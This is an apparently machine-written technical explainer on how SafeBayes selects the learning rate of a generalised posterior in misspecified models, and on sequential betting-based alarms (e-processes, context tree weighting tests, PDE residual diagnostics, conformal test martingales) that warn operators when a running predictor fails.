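### How SafeBayes chooses the rate

The critical rate depends on the unknown truth, so the learner has to choose η from the data. A year after his two-component test, Grünwald proposed SafeBayes, which replaces the search for a partner with sequential prediction:

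1. Choose a grid of rates, such as 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on.
2. For each rate, compute the generalised posterior before every observation, using only the earlier ones.
3. Calculate the log loss of each element on the next observation, and average these losses using the posterior weights. This is the expected loss of a learner who draws one element from the posterior and predicts with it alone.
4. Add up these losses over all observations, and choose the rate with the smallest total. If several rates tie, choose the largest.

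In their regressions, Grünwald and van Ommen used 25 rates between 1 and 1/256, each smaller than the last by a factor of 2^(1/3). With 100 observations, that means computing about 2,500 posteriors.

The procedure above is called the randomised version because its loss is that of a random draw. They also tried an in-model version, which uses the loss of the single element whose parameter is the posterior mean. For a linear regression, this means averaging the coefficients and the variance, then predicting with the resulting element. Neither version's loss includes the extra compression that comes from averaging the elements' probabilities.

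### The mixability gap

The extra loss from drawing an element instead of mixing all of them is what Grünwald calls the mixability gap. On a given data set it is

Σᵢ [ E_θ(−ln p_θ(zᵢ)) − (−(1/η) ln E_θ(p_θ(zᵢ)^η)) ],

where E_θ averages over the generalised posterior just before observation i. He defines the gap as the expected value of this sum under the true distribution. At η = 1 the second term is the log loss of the Bayesian predictive distribution. The gap is then a mixture gain, with a random draw from the posterior in place of the leading distribution. At lower rates the learner raises the probabilities to the power η before mixing and divides the logarithm by η afterwards, just as in the convexity lack of the 2011 method. By Jensen's inequality the gap is never negative, and it is zero when the posterior has all its weight on one element.

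SafeBayes minimises the sum of the mixed loss and this gap. The mixed losses add up to −(1/η) ln Σ W(θ) p(zⁿ | θ)^η, which can only grow as η falls. The gap can be very large at η = 1 if the posterior is spread over distributions that predict badly on their own but well together. SafeBayes therefore lowers η when the reduction in the gap outweighs the increase in the mixed loss. The 2011 method makes the same kind of trade between code length and convexity lack.

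Grünwald proves that when η is at most half the critical rate, the expected excess loss of the drawn elements over the best-in-model distribution is at most a constant times the excess loss of the mixture. For the two coins at half the critical rate, his bound on this constant is about 3. He deduces that SafeBayes performs at least about as well as generalised Bayes would at a quarter of the critical rate, apart from a constant factor and a term that grows only like ln ln n. The result assumes, as in 2011, that the ratio between any two elements' probabilities is bounded.

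### Why not choose η by marginal likelihood?

Bayesians often set an unknown tuning parameter by maximising the marginal likelihood, a procedure called empirical Bayes. Applied to η, it means choosing the rate whose mixed forecasts have the smallest total log loss,

Σᵢ −ln E_θ(p_θ(zᵢ)).

SafeBayes averages the log losses of the individual elements over the posterior, whereas the marginal likelihood uses the log loss of the averaged forecast. Suppose that for the coin with probability 0.4, some rate kept the posterior weight of the 0.9 coin at 0.375. The mixed forecast would equal the truth, with an expected loss of 0.673 nats per toss. The expected loss would be 0.984 for the 0.1 coin alone and 1.149 for a coin drawn from this posterior. The marginal likelihood would therefore favour this rate over one that put all the weight on the 0.1 coin. SafeBayes would favour the rate that put all the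 weight on the 0.1 coin, because the expected loss of a drawn element is an average of the elements' own expected losses and so cannot be lower than that of the best element.

In Grünwald and van Ommen's regressions, the useful mixtures occur at rates near 1, where standard Bayes overfits, so empirical Bayes leaves the rate too high. Empirical Bayes can also set the rate too low. For example, suppose the model consists of normal distributions with variance 1 and unknown mean, the prior on that mean is normal with mean 0 and variance 3, and the data come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 4. The prior's forecast matches the data distribution exactly, so the mixed loss is smallest at η = 0, where the learner never learns the mean.

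Grünwald and van Ommen tested empirical Bayes in a regression with all 50 predictors and a normal prior on the coefficients. The estimated coefficients in this model are those of ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, with a penalty of 1/η. When the model was correct, empirical Bayes was the best method they tried. In their experiment with half the points at zero, it failed, as standard Bayes did. Putting a prior on η gave essentially the same results. They also tried choosing η by leave-one-out cross-validation, which forecasts each observation from all the others. This also did terribly when forecasts were scored by the log loss. With the squared error it gave good predictions, but the analyst could not tell from it how large the errors would be.

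### How well does it work in regression?

With half the points at zero, both versions of SafeBayes avoided most of the overfitting. In the example with powers of a single variable, the randomised version chose η ≈ 0.4 at 100 observations, and its fitted curve stayed close to the true regression function. In the main experiment, both versions soon found the right number of predictors. They needed about twice as many observations as in the control experiment to reach a given squared error, as expected when half the points carry almost no information. Unlike standard Bayes, SafeBayes did hardly any worse when the maximum number of predictors rose from 50 to 100.

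When the model was correct and the learner had to choose the number of predictors, SafeBayes did slightly worse than standard Bayes. In the regression with all 50 predictors, however, it did better, even though the model was again correct. Grünwald and van Ommen traced this to the prior, which gave the coefficients a variance about 1,000 times too large. When they drew the true coefficients from the prior instead, standard Bayes did at least as well on average as any other method. SafeBayes usually chose a learning rate of 1/2 or 1/4 and did only slightly worse. A selected rate below 1 therefore does not prove that the model is wrong, since SafeBayes can also select one when only the prior is poor, or when both the model and the prior are correct.

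Neither version of SafeBayes was better overall. The in-model version usually had the smaller squared error but overestimated its errors. The randomised version estimated its errors well, but in the regression with all 50 predictors its squared error rose for a while as data came in. It was also not competitive when the noise variance was fixed.

These experiments used one kind of prior and artificial data. *Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression* (de Heide, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2019) extended them to the Bayesian lasso, whose prior favours coefficients close to zero. The standard lasso had coped with Grünwald and van Ommen's design, but it failed when de Heide and colleagues fitted a long series of sine and cosine waves to data with a true regression function of zero and half the points at the origin. With 50 observations, the standard posterior fitted the noise, and the variance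 of its forecasts was small near the data points and large between them. At η = 0.25 the variance was almost constant, as it is for every element of the model, and the overfitting disappeared. The horseshoe, another popular prior for problems with many irrelevant predictors, also did much worse than the SafeBayes lasso.

In a logistic regression with 25 irrelevant features, a learning rate of 0.125 gave a much smaller log loss than standard Bayes. De Heide and colleagues set this rate themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that SafeBayes would have found it.

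They then returned to the two real datasets in de Heide's thesis, using time and date to predict temperatures in Seattle and nitrogen dioxide levels in London.

| Mean squared error on test data | Seattle (°C²) | London (ppm²) |
|---|---|---|
| Horseshoe | 6.53 | 1,169 |
| Standard Bayesian lasso | 6.16 | 1,201 |
| Lasso with SafeBayes | 6.04 | 1,142 |

SafeBayes chose a learning rate below 1 for both data sets and had the smallest error. Its error was 2 percent lower than the standard lasso's for Seattle and 5 percent lower for London, whereas in Grünwald and van Ommen's simulations standard Bayes had about three times the best possible squared error. Gains this small on two data sets do not show that analysts should routinely lower the rate.

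The same paper explains when a suitable rate exists. In generalised linear models, the family that includes linear and logistic regression, the critical rate is positive if the model contains the true regression function, large deviations are exponentially rare, and the parameters and predictors are bounded. The noise can otherwise be badly misspecified. If the model uses normal distributions with a fixed variance s² and the true variance is σ², the condition holds exactly when η ≤ s²/σ². This limit is above 1 when the model assumes too large a variance. De Heide and colleagues also found that logistic regression did best with η above 1 when the prior was centred on zero and the best coefficients were far from it. SafeBayes does not test such rates because its grid stops at 1.

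### Are the intervals wide enough?

A posterior can be centred in the right place and still be too narrow. An example is the earlier model of normal distributions with variance 1, now with a flat prior on the mean and a true variance of 4. After n observations, the generalised posterior is centred on the sample mean for every η and has variance 1/(ηn). The sample mean has variance 4/n, so the posterior has the right width only at η = 1/4, which is also the critical rate. At η = 1, a 95 percent credible interval contains the true mean only 67 percent of the time.

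SafeBayes chooses the fastest rate here, η = 1, rather than 1/4. Drawing a mean from the posterior after i observations adds 1/(2ηi) nats to the loss on the next one. From the second observation to the hundredth, these additions total 2.6 nats at η = 1 and 10.4 nats at η = 1/4. The rest of the loss does not depend on η, so the total loss is always smallest at η = 1. The posterior concentrates on the best element at any of these rates, so there is no overfitting for a lower rate to prevent.

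Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, simulated this situation and found that SafeBayes intervals covered the true mean less often as the gap between the two variances grew. They compared SafeBayes with three other methods of choosing η. Holmes and Walker match the information the learner expects to gain from the data with what it would gain if the model were right. Lyddon and colleagues match the spread of the posterior to that of a bootstrap, which repeats the estimation with randomly reweighted data. Syring and Martin adjust η until the 95 percent region contains the estimate from the original data in about 95 percent of resampled data sets.

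The main test was a linear regression with four coefficients, where the size of the noise depended on the first predictor. In the most severe case, the noise had a standard deviation of 1 for the 5 percent of points with the largest values of that predictor and at most 0.1 for the rest. The table shows the average learning rate and how often the nominal 95 percent region contained the true coefficients across 1,000 simulated data sets.

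| Method | η, 100 observations | Coverage | η, 400 observations | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syring and Martin | 0.54 | 98% | 0.53 | 95% |
| SafeBayes | 0.75 | 87% | 0.78 | 84% |
| Holmes and Walker | 0.94 | 80% | 0.89 | 81% |
| Lyddon and colleagues | 2.45 | 38% | 1.25 | 69% |

The average squared error of the estimated coefficients was the same for all four methods, at 0.07 with 100 observations and 0.02 with 400. With only four coefficients, there was little overfitting for a lower rate to reduce, so η affected little besides the width of the region. In the mildest of the three cases, coverage with 100 observations was between 89 and 95 percent for all four methods. In the intermediate case, it stayed in that range for three of them but fell to 76 percent for the method of Lyddon and colleagues. Heavy-tailed noise caused problems only for that method, which tended to choose rates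 that were too high.

The comparison favours the calibration method in one respect, because that method aims for coverage and SafeBayes has a different aim. Martin also helped to develop the calibration method. The results still matter to an analyst who hopes that one choice of η will repair both the predictions and the intervals.

Even a well-chosen learning rate may not give every coefficient's interval the right coverage. In large samples, the posterior's covariance matrix at learning rate η with n observations is V⁻¹/(ηn), where V measures how sharply the expected log loss curves around the best element of the model. The actual covariance of the estimates is V⁻¹ΛV⁻¹/n, where Λ measures how much the slope of the log loss varies between observations. If the model is correct, Λ equals V, so the two covariances are equal at η = 1. If the model is wrong, some η makes them equal only if Λ is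 a multiple of V. In Wu and Martin's regression, the noise is concentrated at large values of the first predictor, so the first coefficient needs a lower rate than the others. A joint region for all four coefficients can have the right coverage while the individual intervals are too narrow or too wide.

### With more data, forecasts hardly depend on η

Another objection is that there may be no best rate for prediction. *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (2024) reports, from theory and experiments, that with even a moderately large sample, all rates within a fixed positive range give virtually identical forecasts. These forecasts also nearly match those of a single fitted element, as long as η is above a threshold that seems to shrink like 1/√n. Choosing η by predictive performance is then ill-defined, because the differences between rates are too small to identify a best one.

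In the normal model with a flat prior, changing the learning rate η can have very little effect on the expected loss. With 100 observations and a true variance of 1, the forecast has variance 1.01 at η = 1 and 1.04 at η = 1/4. The expected losses on the next observation differ by only 0.0002 nats, far less than the random variation in the losses.

This does not contradict the regression experiments, because 100 observations are not a large sample for a model with 50 or 100 predictors. The result suggests that lowering η mainly helps prediction when the model is large relative to the data. With a small model and plenty of data, η matters for the width of the posterior, but predictive performance is of little help in choosing the right width.

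The choice of η is still unsettled. *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (Ray, Avella Medina and Rush, 2026) describes both practical recommendations for the rate and guarantees for the resulting posterior as open questions. It gives conditions under which the moments of the generalised posterior are consistent and its mean is asymptotically normal, even if the rate depends arbitrarily on the data. These conditions make it safer to use a selected rate, but the analyst still has to decide which selection method to use.

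SafeBayes is also very slow to run, according to de Heide and colleagues, and their sampler for logistic regression could not handle data with many predictors. They suggest that cross-validation might replace it, but its theoretical properties for this purpose are unknown. The choice of loss would matter, because cross-validation with the log loss did badly in the earlier regressions.

### Lower the rate, use the mixture or enlarge the model?

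An analyst who has found a mixture gain can also predict with the mixture, or replace the model with a larger one. The table compares the remedies in the normal example, with an assumed variance of 1, a true variance of 4 and 100 observations. It gives the actual coverage of nominal 95 percent intervals for the mean and for the next observation.

| Remedy | Interval for the mean | Interval for the next observation |
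|---|---|---|
| None (η = 1) | 67% | 67% |
| Lower the rate to η = 1/4 | 95% | 68% |
| Spread the means with variance 3 and mix | nearly 100%, almost nine times too wide | 95% |
| Add the variance as a free parameter | 95% | 95% |

Only the larger model corrects both the forecasts and the uncertainty about the mean. Lowering the learning rate corrects the uncertainty about the mean, but every distribution in the original model still has a variance of 1, so the forecasts remain far too narrow. The mixture corrects the forecasts by spreading its weight over many wrong means, but this spread doesn't measure how well the data determine the mean.

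For forecasts that will be judged by log loss, Grünwald sees no good reason to lower the rate, and a predictively oriented posterior or stacking can move closer to the best mixture than standard Bayes does. He gives three situations in which the analyst should lower it:

- The task doesn't allow mixing. A classifier scored by its number of errors has to name one label, and averaging probabilities derived from that score does not in general produce a label that performs as well as the average.
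- The forecasts will be judged by another loss, such as squared error or the error rate. A mixture with a short code can do badly on these, as the regressions and the example of three classifiers showed.
- The analyst wants a single understandable description. A biologist who is reconstructing an evolutionary tree has little use for a good mixture of bad trees.

In all three, it is better to have a posterior that concentrates on the best element, even if a mixture would compress the data better.

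Enlarging the model is the most complete repair if the analyst can tell what is missing. In the normal example, making the variance a free parameter shortens the code by 0.807 nats per observation, while the extra parameter adds only about ½ ln n nats in total, or 2.3 nats for 100 observations. In Grünwald and van Ommen's experiment, the natural extension is a noise variance that depends on the predictors. But the mixture gain doesn't identify the missing part, so the analyst may have to try several extensions. The analyst should then test the chosen one on new data or subtract a penalty for the search.

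A very flexible model could avoid most misspecification. Wu and Martin consider this overkill when the analyst wants only a few quantities, such as regression coefficients, because estimating an entire distribution adds statistical and computational difficulties. Lowering the learning rate is a reasonable compromise if the best-in-model distribution still gives the right answer to the analyst's question. It did in the regression experiments, because the model contained the true regression function and misspecified only the noise. If the true function is a curve and the model contains only straight lines, a lower rate can do no more than lead the learner to the best straight line.

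## Can the test serve as an alarm while a system runs?

Grünwald calls a learner safe if it performs nearly as well as the best distribution in its model, even when the model is wrong. Such a learner lowers its learning rate and keeps running without notifying anyone. An alarm provides a different kind of safety by warning an operator to stop trusting a predictor already in use. A mixture gain can trigger this alarm, but the alarm is useful only if it comes quickly and responds to the errors that matter to the operator.

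### Betting against the running predictor

The test can serve as an alarm while a system runs. Suppose the system's predictor gives each new observation xₜ a probability Pₜ(xₜ) and a rival gives it Qₜ(xₜ), both using only the earlier observations. The alarm tracks a quantity called wealth, which starts at 1 and is multiplied by Qₜ(xₜ)/Pₜ(xₜ) after each observation. The logarithm of the wealth is the code length the rival has saved so far. If the predictor's forecasts are right, the wealth is an e-process, and by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. With α at 5 percent, the operator gets an alert when the wealth reaches 20, a saving of 3.0 nats. An alert is evidence against the combination of the predictor's model and prior.

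A rival can be worse than the predictor and still expose it. For example, suppose a Bayesian predictor with a 0.1 coin and a 0.9 coin in its model has settled on the 0.1 coin, while the true coin lands 1 with probability 0.4. If the rival is the 0.9 coin, the wealth shrinks by an average of 0.439 nats per toss, so an alert is unlikely. The solution is to hedge, by betting only a fraction λ of the current wealth on the rival at each toss and keeping the rest. Each factor is then

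(1−λ) + λ Qₜ(xₜ)/Pₜ(xₜ) = ((1−λ) Pₜ(xₜ) + λ Qₜ(xₜ)) / Pₜ(xₜ),

which is the ratio of an outcome-level mixture to the predictor. With λ at 0.1, the wealth grows by 0.179 nats per toss on average and reaches 20 after about 17 tosses. Hedging also limits the loss on any single toss, here to 0.105 nats. Dividing the wealth only once, at the start, would produce a sequence-level mixture instead. It would not help, because the 10 percent staked on the 0.9 coin would dwindle to almost nothing.

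The alarm is slower if the model has been right for a long time. If the 0.1 coin is right for the first 1,000 tosses, the hedged bet loses about 25 nats. If the true probability then changes to 0.4, the bet needs about 156 tosses to make up this loss and reach a wealth of 20. One remedy is to divide the initial wealth equally among bets that start at 10,000 different times. The bet that starts at the change then has to make up only ln 10,000 ≈ 9.2 nats, and the delay falls to about 68 tosses. The CUSUM procedure instead restarts the bet whenever its wealth falls below 1. This limits how often false alarms occur, but not the probability of ever having one.

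### Bets against context tree weighting

In *Martingale Tests for Model Misspecification in Bayesian Sequence Prediction* (2026), Ng and Ciletti design alarms for context tree weighting (CTW), a Bayesian method that predicts the next bit of a binary sequence. CTW uses trees in which the most recent bits, called the context, determine the probability that the next bit is 1. In one example tree, this probability is 0.1 after a 1, 0.3 after the bits 10, and 0.5 after 00. CTW learns the probabilities from the data. If a context has been followed by *a* zeros and *b* ones so far, the estimated probability of a 1 in that context is (*b* + ½)/(*a* + *b* + 1).

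CTW averages over all trees that use at most the last D bits. *Context Tree Switching* (2011) calls this a "double mixture", over the trees and over their coins' probabilities, and both mixtures are sequence-level. The number of trees grows roughly like 2 to the power 2ᴰ, but a recursive formula computes the average in about D steps per bit. If the source is one of these trees, with eight contexts, coding 10,000 symbols with CTW's forecasts takes on average at most about 0.007 bits per symbol more than coding them with the source's true probabilities. This guarantee fails if the source changes or depends on bits further back than D.

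To look for such failures, Ng and Ciletti convert each forecast into a number u between 0 and 1. If CTW gives a 1 a probability of 0.8, a 0 produces a random u between 0 and 0.2, and a 1 produces a random u between 0.2 and 1. If the forecasts are right, the values of u are independent and uniformly distributed. Low values mean that improbable symbols have appeared. The alarms use three kinds of bet:

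- The power bet multiplies the wealth by κu^(κ−1). With κ = ½, it wins when u is small. A value of 0.01 multiplies the wealth by 5, and a value of 1 halves it.
- The lag bet multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ(uₜ − ½)(uₜ₋ₛ − ½), with λ between 0 and 4. It wins when values s steps apart tend to be high or low together.
- The transformer bet uses a transformer, the kind of neural network behind large language models. From the earlier values, the network estimates the probability b that the next u will exceed ½. The wealth is multiplied by 2b if it does and by 2(1−b) if it doesn't.

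Ng and Ciletti also propose training a transformer on the original bits and betting with the ratio Qₜ/Pₜ directly. They recommend this when a specific rival is available, but their experiments use only the version based on u. They do not hedge either transformer bet, but they note that any weighted average of valid bets is valid, and hedging averages a bet with one that leaves the wealth unchanged.

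| Source | CTW depth | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The pattern 110010111000, repeated | 12 | Lag bets find nothing |
| The same pattern | 3 | Bets on lags 4 to 11 and the power bet find nothing, but adding lag 12 gives a clear win |
| The same pattern, reversed from step 200 | 3 | The power bet detects the reversal, while the lag bet wins throughout but doesn't reliably show the change |
| A coin whose probability of a 1 falls from 0.95 to 0.05 at step 100 | 0 | The power bet's wealth falls until step 100, rises sharply soon after, then returns to near zero as CTW adapts |
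| Each bit computed from the bits 4, 13 and 17 steps back | 3 | The transformer bet usually finds the pattern, but only after more than 1,000 steps |

In the last experiment, each new bit is 1 if an odd number of the three earlier bits are 1s. A depth-3 tree can't distinguish such a sequence from tosses of a fair coin. To use a lag bet, one would have to guess the right combination of lags, whereas the transformer can learn it. Ng and Ciletti ran this experiment and the one with the reversed pattern 20 times each. They show how the wealth changed over time, but give no false alarm rates or average delays.

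### Can the alarm tell drift from too little depth?

Ng and Ciletti argue that, once CTW has seen enough data from a Markov source, it can go seriously wrong only if the source changes or the tree is too shallow. They take a winning power bet as a sign that the source has changed. They reason that CTW eventually learns the correct probabilities given the last D bits, even if the source depends on more bits. The values of u are then uniform within each context, so the power bet has an expected factor of 1 at every step.

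The reversed pattern shows why this can work. A 1 always follows 010 and 101 in the original pattern, but a 0 follows them in the reversed pattern, and a trained depth-3 tree gives that 0 a probability near zero.

However, to control false alarms, the expected factor at each step must equal 1 given the past, not just on average. This fails when the values of u depend on one another. Suppose each toss repeats the previous one with probability 0.99, so heads and tails come in runs of about 100. A depth-0 tree, which is a single coin, settles on a forecast near ½. During a run of the symbol to which the tree gives slightly less probability, every u is below about ½. The power bet with κ = ½ then gains about 0.15 nats per toss, enough to reach the threshold of 20 in about 20 tosses. If the operator starts the bet after a long training period, the wealth reaches this threshold in roughly half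 of all cases, although the source never changes. The wealth eventually goes to zero, as Ng and Ciletti's argument implies, but the operator may already have received an alert by then.

The power bet also fails to detect some changes. If the last source in the table switched to a different set of lags, its bits would still be indistinguishable from fair coin tosses with a depth-3 tree, and u would stay uniform.

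We also can't infer how deep the tree should be from the lag at which a bet wins. The 12-bit pattern repeats every 12 steps, but a tree of depth 5 can predict it perfectly because the last five bits always determine the next one.

### What should happen after an alert?

Ng and Ciletti propose an algorithm that repairs CTW. It starts with depth 3 and runs three alarms, each with a threshold set by the user. If the power bet crosses its threshold, the algorithm discards what CTW has learned and starts again. Otherwise, if two transformer bets both cross their thresholds, it increases the depth by 1. One of these bets uses u, and the other uses the rank of each new value among the earlier ones, which makes it less sensitive to brief bursts of noise.

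The algorithm checks the power bet first. If a tree that is too shallow sets off this bet, as the depth-0 tree did in the example with long runs, the algorithm restarts CTW when it should have increased the depth. As written, it also doesn't reset the wealth after a repair, so the next observation could trigger another repair. Ng and Ciletti acknowledge that the algorithm needs a waiting period so CTW can learn before it is changed again. They also suggest keeping the old predictors and retrying them when the source changes, in case an earlier pattern has returned. They didn't run the repair algorithm in any of their experiments.

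A second algorithm sets how much depth to add by comparing the code lengths of trees with depths D, D−1 and D−2. It relies on a calculation for deterministic sources, in which the last n bits determine the next one. Averaged over all such sources, m bits take about m bits to encode if D is less than n, and about 2ⁿ log₂ m bits if D is at least n. With n = 12, trees with D of at least n give the shorter code only when m exceeds 65,536. Ng and Ciletti conjecture that code lengths start to improve sharply when the tree is within about one to three levels of the right depth, but they say this needs testing in each application.

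### Testing the errors of a physical model

*Sequential Structure-Sensitive Residual Diagnostics for PDE Inverse Problems* (Kazlauskaite, 2026) applies a similar alarm to models based on partial differential equations (PDEs). In an inverse problem, scientists use such a model to infer something they can't measure directly. For example, they might infer the friction beneath a glacier from the measured speed of the ice surface. They often accept the fitted model if its errors are no larger than the measurement noise, but even errors that small can form a pattern that reveals a serious mistake.

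Here P describes the errors as independent normal noise with a known standard deviation. The test compares P with a sequence-level mixture of 156 distributions, each of which adds one of 13 smooth patterns, mostly sine and cosine waves, to the noise at one of 12 strengths. The mixture needs at most ln 156 = 5.0 nats more to encode the data than the best of the 156 distributions does.

Kazlauskaite tested the method on a simulated diffusion problem with 501 measurements. The true diffusivity was a weighted average of the assumed form and another function, and the error grew with the weight on the other function. The table compares the e-process with what Kazlauskaite calls a Bonferroni-style rule, which rejects the model at measurement t if the P-value for the total squared error is at most 0.05/t.

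| Shape of the other function | Its weight | Detected by the e-process | Detected by the Bonferroni-style rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One jump | 0.10 | 100% | 39% |
| Narrow bump | 0.05 | 100% | 52% |
| Three steps | 0.05 | 99% | 15% |
| Straight line | 0.20 | 58% | 12% |
| Straight line | 0.50 | 100% | 42% |

When the model was correct, the e-process gave a false alarm in 0.5 percent of runs and the Bonferroni-style rule in 8.5 percent. The rule is not a valid 5 percent test, because its thresholds add up to about 0.34 over 501 measurements. It also uses only the size of the errors, so the table doesn't show how much of the e-process's advantage comes from betting and how much from looking for patterns.

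With a straight-line function at full weight, the e-process and a conventional test for the same patterns both detected the error in every run, but the e-process needed a median of 44.5 measurements, while the conventional test needed all 501. The usual check on the size of the errors never detected the problem, although one prediction near the boundary was wrong by 15 percent. But in a simulation of an ice stream, the errors were larger, and a sequential test of their size was slightly faster than the e-process, with a median of 31.5 measurements compared with 37.

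The method needs a good estimate of the noise. When the assumed standard deviation was 80 percent of the true value, the false alarm rate rose to 23.5 percent, and at half the true value it reached 94.5 percent. Assuming twice the true value caused no false alarms but raised the median detection delay from 49 measurements to 247.5. The choice of patterns also matters. In the ice-stream problem, with a smaller set that left out the most important wave, the test detected the error in only 25 percent of runs.

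The guarantee applies when the model stays fixed after fitting and the test uses measurements left out of the fit. If the model keeps learning from the test measurements, the test needs to be built differently.

### Has the distribution changed?

Conformal test martingales do not need a correct noise distribution. They score how strange each observation is, for example by the size of the forecast error, and rank that score among the earlier ones. If the scores are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally probable, the ranks give independent, uniform p-values to bet against.

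This tests whether the errors have changed, not whether the predictor is right. If a predictor uses the 0.1 coin while the true coin is always the 0.4 coin, its errors are exchangeable, so the alarm should not go off. A bet on an outcome-level mixture would detect this steady error.

Conformal alarms can also respond to harmless changes. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If its patients become somewhat younger, a standard conformal alarm may go off, even though the predictions may be as good as before because the system has seen many young patients and their risk is easier to predict. Prinster and colleagues therefore reweight the earlier scores to match the new mix of patients.

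They also run a second alarm that looks only at the patients' characteristics. If only the main alarm goes off, they conclude that the relationship between those characteristics and sepsis has changed, for example because of a new microbe. If both go off, the patients may have become too different for reweighting to help. The false alarm guarantee depends on having the right weights, which have to be estimated in practice.

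Conformal alarms become less sensitive after a change as the new observations join the scores used for comparison. In Ng and Ciletti's experiment with the coin that changed at step 100, the conformal bet had stopped gaining before step 150. *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales* (Shaer, Bar and colleagues, 2026) instead compares new observations with a fixed reference set and adjusts the bet for the set's limited size. It reports faster detection than with standard conformal alarms.

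### An alarm that went off in every run

Exchangeability can fail even when nothing is wrong. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (Han and Qu, 2026) tested three pretrained forecasting models, each paired with a small filter that kept correcting its forecasts. A conformal alarm monitored the errors left after correction, and an alert could change the filter's settings. On five recorded data streams, including electricity use, traffic and weather, the alarm went off at least once in all 135 runs. If the scores had been exchangeable, a valid 5 percent test would have gone off in at most about 7 of those runs.

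The streams may have contained real changes, so some of these alerts could have been correct. But the alarm also went off 33 to 42 times in each of 60 runs on artificial data whose source never changed. When Han and Qu gave the same alarm artificial scores that really were exchangeable, it went off in at most 1 of 60 runs.

In *The Premise Is the Problem*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the alerts on artificial data occurred because the filter was still learning the size of the noise. Fixing this estimate nearly eliminated those alerts but made no difference on the recorded streams, where overlapping forecasts were part of the problem. Each forecast covered 96 steps, so consecutive forecasts shared 95 of their 96 target values, and one unusual value could affect 96 scores in a row. In a simulation with correct forecasts, this overlap alone raised the number of runs with an alert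 from 2 or 3 out of 60 to 58 or 59.

Using only every 96th score restored the guarantee in that simulation. On the recorded streams, it reduced the number of runs with an alert from all 45 to 10 or 11. Overlap therefore doesn't explain all the alerts, since the data themselves are dependent.

A bet of Q against P can count missed dependence as an error in P's forecasts if P gives a probability for each observation given all earlier ones. An alert caused by that dependence is then correct. But overlapping 96-step forecasts don't provide such probabilities.

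The response to the alerts did more damage than the alerts themselves. During a brief disturbance in the weather data, repeated alerts kept the filter in its emergency settings. With one forecasting model, the largest squared error was about 12 times as large as without the alarm. With the other two, the errors grew so large that the runs ended early. Han and Qu traced these errors mainly to one response, which reset the filter's estimate of its own uncertainty.

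A predictor that keeps learning can also make a change harder to detect. Han and colleagues introduced a lasting change and monitored the errors for 960 steps. An alarm based on the original forecasting model's errors went off in 28 of 45 runs, but an alarm based on the errors that remained after a filter corrected the forecasts never went off. Keeping an unchanged copy of the predictor can therefore make a change easier to detect. The copy can also serve as a fallback, since the filter made the forecasts worse in 29 of 30 comparisons when it used feedback that would be available in real use.

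None of these experiments monitored a system in live use. Ng and Ciletti used artificial sequences, Kazlauskaite simulated the measurements, and Han and colleagues replayed recorded data. Prinster and colleagues also report tests on real-world datasets. Such tests can measure delays and false alarms, but they don't show whether operators respond well to the alerts or whether the alerts prevent harm.

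### Errors that matter and errors that don't

An alarm based on code length can detect an error that makes no difference to the operator. In the earlier regression where the noise varied with x, the flat line predicted the mean of y perfectly, but a mixture of lines saved 0.077 nats per observation. A bet on that mixture would trigger an alert after about 39 observations. An operator who uses only the predicted means would have no reason to act on the alert.

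Some serious errors, by contrast, hardly affect the log loss. Suppose a predictor gives a machine a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each day, but the true chance is 1 in 1,000. A rival with the correct probability gains only 0.0014 nats per day on average, so an alert takes about 2,100 days, by which time the machine has failed about twice. Lowering the threshold would produce alerts sooner but also more false alarms.

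Good predictions on some points can also offset serious errors on others. In the earlier calculation with easy and hard points, the predictive distribution had the same log loss as the best-in-model distribution but 69 percent higher squared error. A bet on the best-in-model distribution would therefore gain nothing on average. If the operator cares only about squared error, it makes more sense to monitor that directly. Podkopaev and Ramdas have developed sequential tests that track a chosen loss, although Prinster and colleagues say that such tests tend to detect harmful changes more slowly than conformal alarms.
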